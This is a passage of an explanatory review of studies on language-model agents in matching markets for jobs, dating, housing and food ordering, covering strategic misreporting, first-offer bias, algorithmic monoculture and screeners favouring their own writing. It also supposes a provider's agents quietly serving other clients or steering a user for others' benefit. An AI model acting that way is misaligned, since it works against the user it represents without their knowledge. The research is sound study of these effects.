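Top trading cycles was the main exception to the theory. A proposer can't gain by misreporting under it, yet Gemini's agents were less honest than under the efficiency-adjusted version, where a proposer sometimes can. GPT's agents were generally more honest under top trading cycles. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the rules may have been too complicated for the models, or that the agents reasoned their way into misreporting needlessly. GPT-5.2 might do better with extended reasoning, but they didn't test that.

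The wording mattered too. The three descriptions had the same rules and preferences, but agents were less honest in the "job market" than in the other two, by about 4 percentage points on average. Efficient matchings were also less common, at 60% compared with 67%. The effect was clearest with GPT-5.2. The cause is unclear, but the models may have learned from career advice that job seekers should be strategic. Anyone planning to use such agents in hiring therefore has a reason to test them with the exact wording they will see.

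The models' training data probably also covered these mechanisms. Some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. Decades of papers explain that proposers should be honest under deferred acceptance, so the 95% may partly reflect recall. Recall can't be the full explanation, because textbooks give the same advice for top trading cycles. A better test would use an unfamiliar mechanism, or change one rule of a familiar one so that the textbook answer is wrong.

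Under deferred acceptance, agents on the receiving side have the best reason to lie, but receivers in the experiment submitted no lists. We therefore don't know whether an employer's agent would find the trick that X used when it listed only B. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which was all the information they needed to find it.

### A marriage market with a bandit

*From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a Chinese marriage market with 50 male and 50 female agents. Each agent has an age, income, level of education, family background, housing status and appearance. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores how desirable each agent would find each possible partner, from 0 to 100. Each agent learns who is likely to say yes through its own bandit algorithm, while the language model itself does not learn.

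The market works like this:

1. The program picks a person at random and shows them up to 25 random people of the opposite sex who are still available.
2. The person's agent ignores anyone who scores no better than their current partner. Single people have a minimum score of 25.
3. For everyone else, the agent multiplies the improvement in score by an optimistic estimate of the chance of acceptance, then proposes to the person with the highest result.
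4. The other person accepts if the proposer scores higher than their own current partner or minimum. The two then leave any partners they had. After a rejection, the agent updates its estimates and may try someone else.
5. At the end of each period, every couple has a 5% chance of becoming permanent and leaving the market. The simulation lasts up to 500 periods.

Suppose a man's current partner scores 50. One woman scores 80 but has an estimated 20% chance of accepting him, and another scores 65 with an estimated 60% chance. The expected gain is 30 × 0.2 = 6 for the first and 15 × 0.6 = 9 for the second, so his agent proposes to the second. Pokharel and Das used a similar product of value and chance of winning, but their agents had to learn both, whereas the agent here knows a person's score as soon as it meets them.

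The table gives averages over 50 runs. Welfare is the average score that people in couples give their partners.

| Method | Welfare | Blocking pairs | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance (Gale–Shapley) | 54.87 | 0 | 873 |
| Language model picks the whole matching from the rankings | 54.63 | 9.4 | – |
| Agents propose to a random person who would be an improvement | 55.24 | 38.0 | 13,782 |
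| Agents propose to the biggest improvement | 55.92 | 17.6 | 16,753 |
| Agents also learn who will accept | 56.01 | 16.3 | 16,592 |

Welfare was 1.14 points out of 100 higher with the learning agents than under deferred acceptance, but their matches left about 16 blocking pairs. Although that is a small share of the 2,500 possible couples, those pairs could include up to about 32 of the 100 people.

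Bandit learning explains very little of the gain. Agents that ignored the chance of acceptance scored 55.92, only 0.09 less, while results typically varied by about 0.5 from run to run. Fan and colleagues call the improvement modest. Most of the gain over deferred acceptance seems to come from letting people keep changing partners without requiring the final matching to be stable.

A platform that had all the scores could compute the matching with the highest total instead of running deferred acceptance, so the results also don't show that a platform does worse than decentralised agents. The welfare measure leaves out people without a partner, so a method can raise its average by leaving people single if they would have had low-scoring matches.

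Another problem is that the learning agents made about 166 proposals per person. Software could answer that many, but it would be impractical if a human had to read a profile for each one. The simulation does not penalize agents for making or answering proposals, so it leaves out congestion.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether experience from earlier markets helps. They used previous runs to give one man's agent a model of who accepts whom, let everyone else's agents start from scratch, and repeated this for each of the 50 men. On average, 11 men got a better partner, 13 got a worse one, and 26 saw no change. When all the men's agents started with shared experience, they made about 4% fewer proposals, but welfare hardly changed. Knowing who is likely to accept doesn't make anyone more willing to accept, and the other men's agents now have the same information. Pooled experience may therefore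 save effort without improving matches, at least when agents already know what their users want.

### Do the scores match what people want?

The scores in this market are only useful if they resemble real preferences. Fan and colleagues compared them with a statistical model based on a Chinese experiment in which people chose between hypothetical partners. The language model and the statistical model ranked a typical pair of candidates in the same order roughly 85% of the time for men's preferences and 80% for women's.

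The prompts already described what the Chinese experiment had found, such as that men put appearance first and women put more weight on housing and income. The comparison therefore mostly shows that the language model followed instructions. Without these instructions, agreement in a smaller test fell to about 64% for men and 70% for women, where guessing would give 50%. Even with them, fewer than half of the language model's top three candidates for a person were also in the statistical model's top three, and the top of the list matters most when someone is looking for one partner.

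A dating agent has to predict its own user's choices, but even a perfect score on this test would only show that the model can predict those of a typical man or woman of a certain kind.

Haoyang Shang, Zhengyang Yan and Xuan Liu tried to predict how compatible individual couples would be by simulating dates between users' agents. As Hoshino and colleagues describe it, two agents take on the personalities of two users and act out a date, a conflict over careers or a talk about having children. Another language model then scores how compatible the pair seem. Shang and colleagues report that this predicted long-term relationship stability significantly better than traditional methods, which compare static profiles.

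Repeating simulated dates doesn't correct a consistent error, and the same is true of the free interviews in the work of Mirfakhar and colleagues. If a user's agent is more patient than the user, it will be too patient in every simulated date.

### Taking the first offer

Agents that choose sensibly from a complete list may still choose badly when offers arrive one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order Mexican food or hire contractors. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The customer's agent searches for businesses and messages their agents, which reply with offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

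Every model Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some settings. GPT-4.1 gave the most balanced result when hiring contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though in that GPT-4.1 setting the first offer was chosen about 4.5 times as often as the third.

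The order of businesses in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose three identical businesses about equally often, wherever they appeared in the list. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from accepting an offer before others arrive. A business may gain more customers by replying a few seconds sooner than by lowering its prices or improving its food.

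It is less certain how much the first-offer bias harms customers. Taking the first offer did no harm if the competing offers were as alike as the businesses in the list-order test. When the search returned the three best businesses for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the bias contributed, since a longer list makes the first reply more likely to come from an unsuitable business.

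This buying market differs from hiring or dating because a restaurant doesn't care who orders its tacos and can usually serve the next customer as well. If a customer's agent takes the first offer, the loss falls mainly on that customer. An employer with one job can't hire the next applicant once it has filled the job, so the same habit would hurt other people too.

Deferred acceptance depends on receivers waiting before they commit. In the version of the three-by-three example in which A and B both want X most, it gives B the job at X and A the job at Y. If A's agent instead applies one second before B's and X's agent accepts at once, A gets X and B gets Y, which makes B and X a blocking pair.

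Agents could therefore also tend to take the first acceptable option in matching markets, where this would do more harm. Berlin's public landlords have largely ended the race to reply first by using random draws, but landlords' agents might bring it back. The effect may differ in size, though, because employers can tell their agents to wait until a closing date, and many employers already set one.

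Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could win orders with false claims, such as invented awards and reviews. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted these claims, but GPT-4o and some smaller models paid more to the businesses that made them. The better models may therefore resist crude fake credentials in hiring too, but an invented degree on an otherwise ordinary CV would be harder to spot than a restaurant description full of awards in capital letters.

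### Newer models and first impressions

Later studies have tested newer models for related biases, but most examine the order of a list instead of the order of replies. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in New York. Five small, older models picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to price, quality or other features. More capable models generally chose more consistently.

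Greater capability doesn't seem to remove the problem everywhere, however. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small versions of GPT-5.4 chose between software tools with identical descriptions. They picked the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude favoured the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that shopping agents strongly preferred the first option.

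First offers can also influence a negotiation even if nobody accepts them. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that the opening proposal pulled the final price towards it even when frontier models bargained. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a trading market also affected the other side's opening offers, although that side could have ignored it. An agent that names a figure first in a pay negotiation may therefore gain an advantage.

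None of these newer studies repeats the test by Bansal and colleagues in which offers arrive one after another. A model that compares two hotels fairly on one page may still accept the first offer it receives, so the newer results neither confirm nor overturn the earlier ones.

### Comparing the three markets

| | Hoshino and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
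| Market | Jobs, schools or nurseries | Marriage | Food and contractors |
| Size | 5 on each side | 50 on each side | Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses |
| What the language model decides | Which list to submit, or whom to approach and accept | How desirable each person is | Whom to contact and which offer to take |
| What an agent knows about others | Everyone's preferences | Public profiles of the people it meets | What it finds by searching and asking |
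| What an agent learns from earlier attempts | Nothing, except within a negotiation | Who is likely to accept | Nothing, except within one customer's search |

Deferred acceptance beat negotiation in one of the first two studies and lost to decentralised agents in the other, but the studies measured success differently. They agree on stability, since Fan and colleagues' decentralised markets always had more blocking pairs on average than deferred acceptance, which had none. The agents also had different tasks. In the marriage market, a fixed formula chose whom to propose to, so the language model never had to plan a search or decide when to stop.

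None of the three studies tests the kind of learning in the bandit theory, where an agent finds out what a match is worth by trying it. Hoshino and colleagues gave agents a complete ranking, Fan and colleagues gave them a score at first sight, and Bansal and colleagues told them which items and features the customer wanted. A closer test would have agents match repeatedly, see a noisy reward each time and submit new rankings as they learn. It could show whether a language model explores enough, and whether it gets stuck on a false ranking as p3's agent did.

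Hoshino and colleagues chose complete information because it makes misreporting easiest, which makes it a hard test of honesty. But it also makes negotiation easier, since every agent knows who might accept it. Agents that had to discover this by asking might take longer to find a stable matching, or fail to find one more often.

Giving agents ready-made preferences also removes a large part of a real agent's job. A job seeker might say only that they want interesting work within an hour of home, leaving the agent to decide how much extra pay would make up for a longer commute. How an agent fills such gaps can make a large difference. In Kireyev's hotel experiment, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while a smaller model, Phi-4 Mini, averaged $393 when given the same choices. The models that responded to the hotels' features also valued quality more than human guests have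 in studies, so a user who left the choice to one of them might well pay for a better room than they would have picked themselves.

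## What changes when many agents run on the same model?

When many agents run on the same model, they tend to make the same mistakes about the same people. Suppose a candidate would suit ten employers, and each employer's agent has a 0.3 chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the agents judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the candidate is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 0.000006. If all ten rely on one model that gives the same verdict every time, the chance is 0.3. Such candidates average three rejections either way, but most get between one and five when the agents are independent, whereas with the shared model seven in ten get none and three in ten are rejected by every employer.

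*Monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so they make the same mistakes. The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. Hiring is more complicated, because a job that one candidate doesn't get usually goes to somebody else.

### A more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

The formal theory starts with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

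Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's error models, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
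|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it. Each then gets 123.6 on average, but would have got 124.1 if both had ranked candidates themselves. They do worse because they both rely on the same ranking. If the algorithm puts the worst candidate second, the firm that hires second takes that candidate, but it might have avoided the mistake by making its own ranking.

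Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under this error model, for any level of accuracy in the firms' own rankings, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. The losses in their examples are mostly small. With another error model, one example has a loss of about 4%, and in a market with three firms the quality of the average hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm makes everyone better off, and under one standard error model sharing does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

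### The number of jobs stays the same

In that model, candidates take whatever offer they get. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a large market where applicants have preferences too and the outcome is a stable matching. All firms want the same qualities but see only a noisy estimate of each applicant. Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate. Otherwise, each firm gets its own.

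The firms fill the same number of jobs in both cases, so the same number of applicants go without, and the 0.3 in the ten-employer example can't stay fixed. Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 500 jobs at 25 firms. With a shared estimate, every firm can set its bar so that half the applicants clear it. With independent estimates, each applicant has 25 chances, and almost everyone would get an offer at that bar. The firms would have to raise it until each accepted about 2.7% of applicants, and 500 people would again have no job.

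Running many agents on the same model changes who gets hired and where. Under monoculture, an applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can pick their favourite. In Peng and Garg's model, where applicants' tastes are random, everyone who is hired gets their first choice. When firms estimate applicants' quality independently, many hired applicants have fewer offers to choose from.

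Firms do worse under monoculture, where they all rely on the same estimate of each applicant. When each firm makes its own estimate, an applicant's highest estimate decides whether they get a job. With many firms, the highest estimate separates good applicants from mediocre ones very well, provided extreme errors are rare enough, so nearly all the jobs go to the strongest applicants. Under monoculture, some strong applicants get no job, and weaker applicants whom the algorithm overrates take their places. A strong applicant has a better chance of getting their favourite job under monoculture, but also a higher risk of getting none.

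Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture need not shut more people out, because the number of jobs is fixed. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up jobless whether or not the firms share a ranking. They take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm loses the benefit of many opinions and tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate. Combining many algorithms could fix this, though they are unsure whether that is practical.

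The argument about numbers is convincing for a single round of hiring, but less so over several years. If the same model screens the same people again, those it underrates will probably fail again, whereas independent errors would fall on different people each time. The same number of people could be out of work each year, but more of them would be out of work for a long time.

### Chasing the same candidates

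Reaching a stable matching may take many offers and rejections. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies a market where firms have only one round of interviews. All firms see the same score for each applicant, the applicant's chance of passing an interview. Firms make an offer to everyone who passes, and an applicant with several offers picks one at random.

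Suppose two firms can each interview 200 of the same 1,000 applicants. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone who would pass at one firm would also pass at the other. If both firms interview the top 200, about 180 pass, and each firm hires about 90. If they divide the top 400 between them, about 320 pass, and each firm hires about 160.

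Each firm can benefit from departing from the ranking. If both firms interview an applicant with a score of 0.9, each has a 0.45 chance of hiring them, but a firm that is alone in interviewing an applicant with a score of 0.7 has a 0.7 chance. With more firms, the best plan can be to interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skip the second. When each firm can interview only a very small share of the applicants, N firms that avoid interviewing the same people hire almost N times as many in total as N firms that all follow the ranking.

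These collisions resemble those in the bandit models, but here they happen because all the firms know the same thing. A firm can't easily learn to avoid them, because its own records contain little information about whom its rivals are interviewing. Baek and colleagues estimate that it would need on the order of hundreds of observations even in a very simple case, so the platform would have to tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant. Their model also treats all successful hires as equally valuable, but a firm that cares a lot about hiring the very best person has less reason to look further down the list.

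### Different models often make the same mistakes

Employers could avoid monoculture by using different models, but only if those models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some questions probably have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would explain part of the agreement. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Employers who all switch to the best available models may therefore get less variety than they expect.

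Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used a mixture of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable.

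When Kim and colleagues simulated stable matchings instead, the results largely fitted Peng and Garg's theory. When every firm used the same model, applicants got jobs they liked better, but firms hired fewer of the applicants human raters had judged best. Sending many applications also helped less when firms shared a model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job if all firms used one model, and seven times as likely if firms chose at random. Firms did best with the latest models, even though these made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, so accuracy can matter more than variety.

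Newer models show the same problem. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models from different companies choose between pairs of made-up applicants in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Chance alone would exclude about 1%. The *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6%. After the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, they excluded 17.3%.

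Much of this increase may reflect better judgement, because the trained models relied more on skills, degrees and job history, and one applicant in each pair had to lose. Better judgement is a less likely explanation for the difference by age, because Bone and colleagues changed each profile's graduation dates but kept its qualifications the same. The models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. Using several models would not protect older applicants much if all the models had learned the same bias.

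### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real hiring involves an older kind of software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records come from pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and scores their play with several hundred models, some of which are used for more than one job. On average, 42% of applications received a negative recommendation, which usually meant rejection.

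If every decision had been independent at that average rate, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have failed at all four, and about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have failed at all ten. The actual shares were 10% and 4%. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where the number of applicants rejected by every firm was about what independent decisions would produce.

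The shared models are only part of the explanation. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at every employer. The data also don't show whether the rejected people would have done the jobs badly. But when Bommasani and colleagues had 939 applicants scored by 495 of the models, each applicant passed at least 52. An applicant would have to apply for about 25 different jobs to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. That gives applicants, or their agents, another reason to send more applications.

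Hedden and Raghavan think a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics records suggest that this depends on whether the auditor pools all jobs or checks each one separately. Across all jobs, the software passed 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, about one in ten fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by more than chance would explain.

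### Screeners that prefer their own writing

If applicants' agents and employers' agents use the same model, the employers' agents can also be biased towards text that model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were common and had several models rewrite only the summary at the top. They then had each model compare its own summary with the human one and choose the stronger.

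After adjusting for differences in writing quality, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models chose their own version over the original roughly 84% to 91% of the time, sometimes even when human judges preferred the original. In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

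The results were much more mixed when a model compared its own text with another model's. GPT-4o, for example, tended to prefer DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. The bias against human writing could be reduced. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text cut the gap between how often it chose its own summaries and how often it chose human ones from 82 to 61 percentage points. Letting two small models vote alongside it cut the gap to 30.

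The screeners in this experiment saw only the summaries, which probably made style matter more than it would in practice. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, the most favoured writer's applications scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points, and self-preference ranged from practically nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

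Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, the stronger half of the candidates used a small free model and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. The choice of model kept about two of the 25 strong candidates off the shortlist, and random variation in the scores kept off about two more. Pagan and colleagues traced most of the screeners' preferences to features of the text, above all how closely the letter matched the job advertisement. Many screeners gave higher scores for the same features, so an applicant may gain more from using a model whose letters score well with many screeners than from guessing which model the employer uses. The study included no human-written letters, so it doesn't show whether the much larger bias against them has also shrunk.

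### Shared software for setting rents

Landlords have also relied on shared software, but the best-known case is about setting rents, not choosing tenants. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents. ProPublica reported that federal prosecutors said the program let landlords compete less and raise prices by drawing on their rivals' confidential data.

RealPage and the U.S. Department of Justice announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). Under the terms described in MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential information to recommend rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. The department also required a court-appointed monitor. RealPage denies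 any wrongdoing, and the settlement does not decide whether the software broke the law.

Two large landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have also settled. The judge approved Greystar's agreement in March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*) and LivCor's by 1 July (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*). The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (Colorado Attorney General, 2026) contains no admission of liability.

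Shared pricing and monoculture in matching are separate problems. A recommended rent affects what every tenant pays, but it doesn't decide which of five applicants gets the flat. Ten landlords who use the same screening model can all reject the same applicant without exchanging any confidential data. Landlords with ten different pricing models could still push up rents if all the models drew on the same private records.

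The two problems could occur together in hiring. If one company's agents advised many employers on pay, using what each planned to offer, that would look much more like the RealPage case than like ten employers making the same mistake. The information sharing that Baek and colleagues want from platforms is a milder example. Telling a firm that four rivals plan to interview a candidate prevents wasted interviews, but it also reveals part of those rivals' plans.

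### One company on both sides

A company whose agents serve both sides may know things that neither side would tell the other. Suppose a job seeker tells their agent they would accept $70,000, and the employer tells its agent it would pay $90,000. Any salary in between makes both better off than no deal, so the company can shift up to $20,000 from one to the other without losing the match. Employers pay Jack & Jill's fees, which gives that company a reason to keep them happy, though it also needs job seekers to trust it.

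The provider could also favour some clients over others. It could send its best candidates to the employers who pay most, or make one client's agent work for another client's benefit. Self-preference could produce a similar result unintentionally if a company sold writing help to applicants and screening to employers, and both products used the same model. Pagan and colleagues recommend keeping those two roles separate for this reason. Their experiment tested models, not a company with clients on both sides, so it can't show how often real providers exploit such a position.

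The same position would also let a provider prevent collisions. Suppose 100 job seekers can each apply to one of 100 employers, and public reviews put one employer slightly ahead of the rest. If all the agents use the same model and see only those reviews, they may all pick that employer, and 99 people get no job. If each agent picks at random, about 63 employers receive at least one application. If the provider assigns each agent a different employer, all 100 do.

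The agents' choices therefore depend on the shared model, the information each agent has about its user, and whether the provider coordinates them. In the three-by-three example, three agents running on one model would still send three different rankings because their users want different things.

A provider may not have to assign anyone. In Baek and colleagues' numerical tests, a central planner produced at most 15% more hires than firms that knew where the competition was and acted in their own interests. In that setting, the shared system mainly has to supply that information, which requires less control than running the whole market.

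A shared system could also coordinate exploration by sending one user to an unfamiliar employer and sharing what it learns with the others. An independent agent has little reason to try an employer that looks slightly worse than the alternatives, since its own user bears the whole risk. A provider with thousands of users could justify the trial because later users would benefit. But the first user might have been better off elsewhere, and may not know that their agent chose the job partly to help other people.

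## Which market rules work with AI agents, and what should people delegate to them?

Application limits, fees and scarce signals of interest have the best evidence, and all three can still work when agents apply on people's behalf. However, limits and signals depend on knowing who is behind each account, because a person with ten accounts gets ten allowances. Clearing houses work well in a few markets, but agents remove only one of the obstacles to using them in most hiring and dating. People can delegate much of the searching at little risk, but they have more reason to keep the final acceptance for themselves, since it is usually the hardest step to undo.

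### Why clearing houses are rare

A clearing house collects participants' rankings by a deadline and then matches them, often by deferred acceptance. The American clearing house for new doctors fills more than 40,000 training posts a year, and New York City uses a similar system for high-school places.

Doctors finish medical school at about the same time and start work in the summer, so they lose little by waiting for one matching day. A hospital programme normally pays all its first-year trainees the same, so applicants can rank programmes without guessing what pay they could negotiate. Both sides also commit in advance to accept the result.

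Ordinary hiring mostly lacks these features. A dental practice whose receptionist leaves in October can't wait until March to hire a replacement. Pay is often negotiable, so an applicant may prefer job X to job Y at equal pay, but Y to X if Y offers $5,000 more. Economists have had matching procedures for negotiable pay since the 1980s, but agents would have to report preferences over jobs at many salaries. Daters have no common starting date either, and few would commit in advance to a partner picked by a computer.

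People also form preferences by meeting. Applicants for training in ear, nose and throat surgery attended about 12 interviews each in 2024, according to a survey analysed in *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations* (Hatley, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The clearing house operates only after the interviews, so it doesn't prevent congestion before them. *Oh, the Places You Will Go* (Mahoney, Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports that applications per applicant have risen in every participating medical specialty over the past decade and doubled in many.

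*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) emphasises a different obstacle, which is that people find it hard to rank hundreds of options. An agent could rank them from a written description of what its user wants. This would help, and the language-model agents that Hoshino and colleagues tested generally did better with a clearing mechanism than by negotiating. But timing would still be a problem. If a platform ran deferred acceptance every Friday, a job seeker might accept one job and then see their ideal job open the following Tuesday. Running it once a year would put more jobs in each round, but people would have to wait months for work.

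### Limits on applications

In *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024) tested a mild limit on applications in an online labour market. According to Horton and Vasserman's slides, *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, the site hid a job from new applicants after 50 active applications or five days, but the employer could reopen it by clicking a button. The number of applicants fell by 11%, with no discernible effect on whether the employer hired anyone or on the quality of the match. The missing applications would therefore have taken up job seekers' time without any detectable benefit to employers.

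The experiment predates widespread use of agents, and agents might make this kind of cap work badly. If they can apply within seconds, the first 50 applications may come from whoever has the fastest software. Bansal and colleagues found a similar advantage for speed in their simulated market. Limiting how many applications each person can send avoids this race and gives agents a reason to pick the employers that suit their users best, but it is harder on people who need many attempts to find a job.

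Platforms can also spread applicants out by showing them how many people have applied for each vacancy. In field experiments, Fradkin, Horton and Bhole found that job seekers moved towards less crowded vacancies when they had better information about these numbers. Agents could use them too, but if thousands reacted at once, they might crowd into a different vacancy.

### Fees and deposits

An application fee makes each extra application cost something again, even if an agent writes it. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* examines a large online labour market that introduced application costs. Workers sent fewer bids, chose jobs that suited them better and made more effort to stand out, for instance by messaging employers directly. But they also took fewer risks, becoming more likely to apply for jobs that needed familiar skills and less likely to apply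 to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. A fee can therefore discourage the exploration that learning agents need.

*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a blog essay, describes a simulation of customers looking for contractors. This is the only evidence here on fees in a market full of agents. When every customer had an agent, the share of messages that got a response fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit from the market fell by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. The size of these effects depends on the simulation's settings, so the results are better evidence that fees could help than of how much they would help.

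Fees are hardest on people with little money, including many who are out of work. Many countries also restrict what employment agencies can charge job seekers. A deposit that applicants got back when they attended an interview would be fairer, but it would mainly deter people who didn't plan to attend. It would lose much of that effect if an agent could attend for them.

### Scarce signals of interest

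A signal can be free and still be informative if each person has only a few. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each economist on the job market signal interest to two employers. It advises applicants to choose employers that are likely to interview them only if they send a signal, and these may not be their two favourites.

In *Propose with a rose*, Lee and Niederle (2014) tested the idea with 613 daters in South Korea. Over five days, each person could propose to up to ten others and attach a "virtual rose" to some of the proposals. A randomly chosen 20% of participants had eight roses, and the rest had two. Recipients then had four days to accept or reject.

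Adding a rose to a proposal raised its chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about 20%. The increase was more than 50% when the company rated the sender's group as more desirable than the recipient's. Without a rose, these recipients may have doubted that the sender was serious. People who received a rose also accepted more proposals in total, so roses probably created extra dates instead of just moving them from one sender to another.

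Many daters used their roses poorly. About 32% of men and 69% of women sent some proposals without a rose while they still had roses left, and around 30% of roses went to people in the most desirable group, who didn't respond to roses. An agent could easily avoid the first mistake and might learn to avoid the second. Employers have a reason to value such signals now that an AI can write a tailored letter to every employer. Greenhouse, for example, lets applicants mark one application a month as their "Dream Job".

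Signals have become less scarce in medical training. In ear, nose and throat surgery, the allowance rose from 7 signals in 2023 to 25 in 2024, and the average number of applications fell from 78.5 to 46.9 among the applicants in Hatley and colleagues' survey. The average number of interviews they attended fell only slightly, from 13.2 to 11.9. Each signal is weaker evidence of interest when applicants can send 25, but a programme that doesn't receive one may infer that the applicant isn't interested. *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties* reports that 95.5% of those who matched in 2024 had signalled to the programme they joined. The signals therefore seem to have worked partly as an unofficial limit on applications. This evidence is weaker than the rose experiment, because only 28% of applicants answered the survey over the whole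 period and there was no comparison group.

### Restricting who proposes and what they see

Bumble originally required women to start the conversation in heterosexual matches. In *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms*, Kanoria and Saban study when such a rule helps. In their model, people must make an effort to learn how much they like a particular partner. In a job market where job seekers outnumber employers, the job seekers propose, because employers can wait for proposals without risking rejection. Most of these proposals fail, so job seekers can't be choosy.

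If the platform lets only employers propose, job seekers can choose among the offers they get. Job seekers gain a lot, and employers lose little because their offers are seldom rejected. TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, made a similar change in 2014, when clients began contacting workers instead of workers bidding for jobs. Kanoria and Saban cite research by Zoë Cullen and Chiara Farronato which found that search took less effort and more matches formed after the redesign. An older model by Dorothea Herreiner reaches the opposite conclusion, because it assumes that proposers can't coordinate and several may approach the same person. That would be less of a problem if agents shared information about whom they are approaching.

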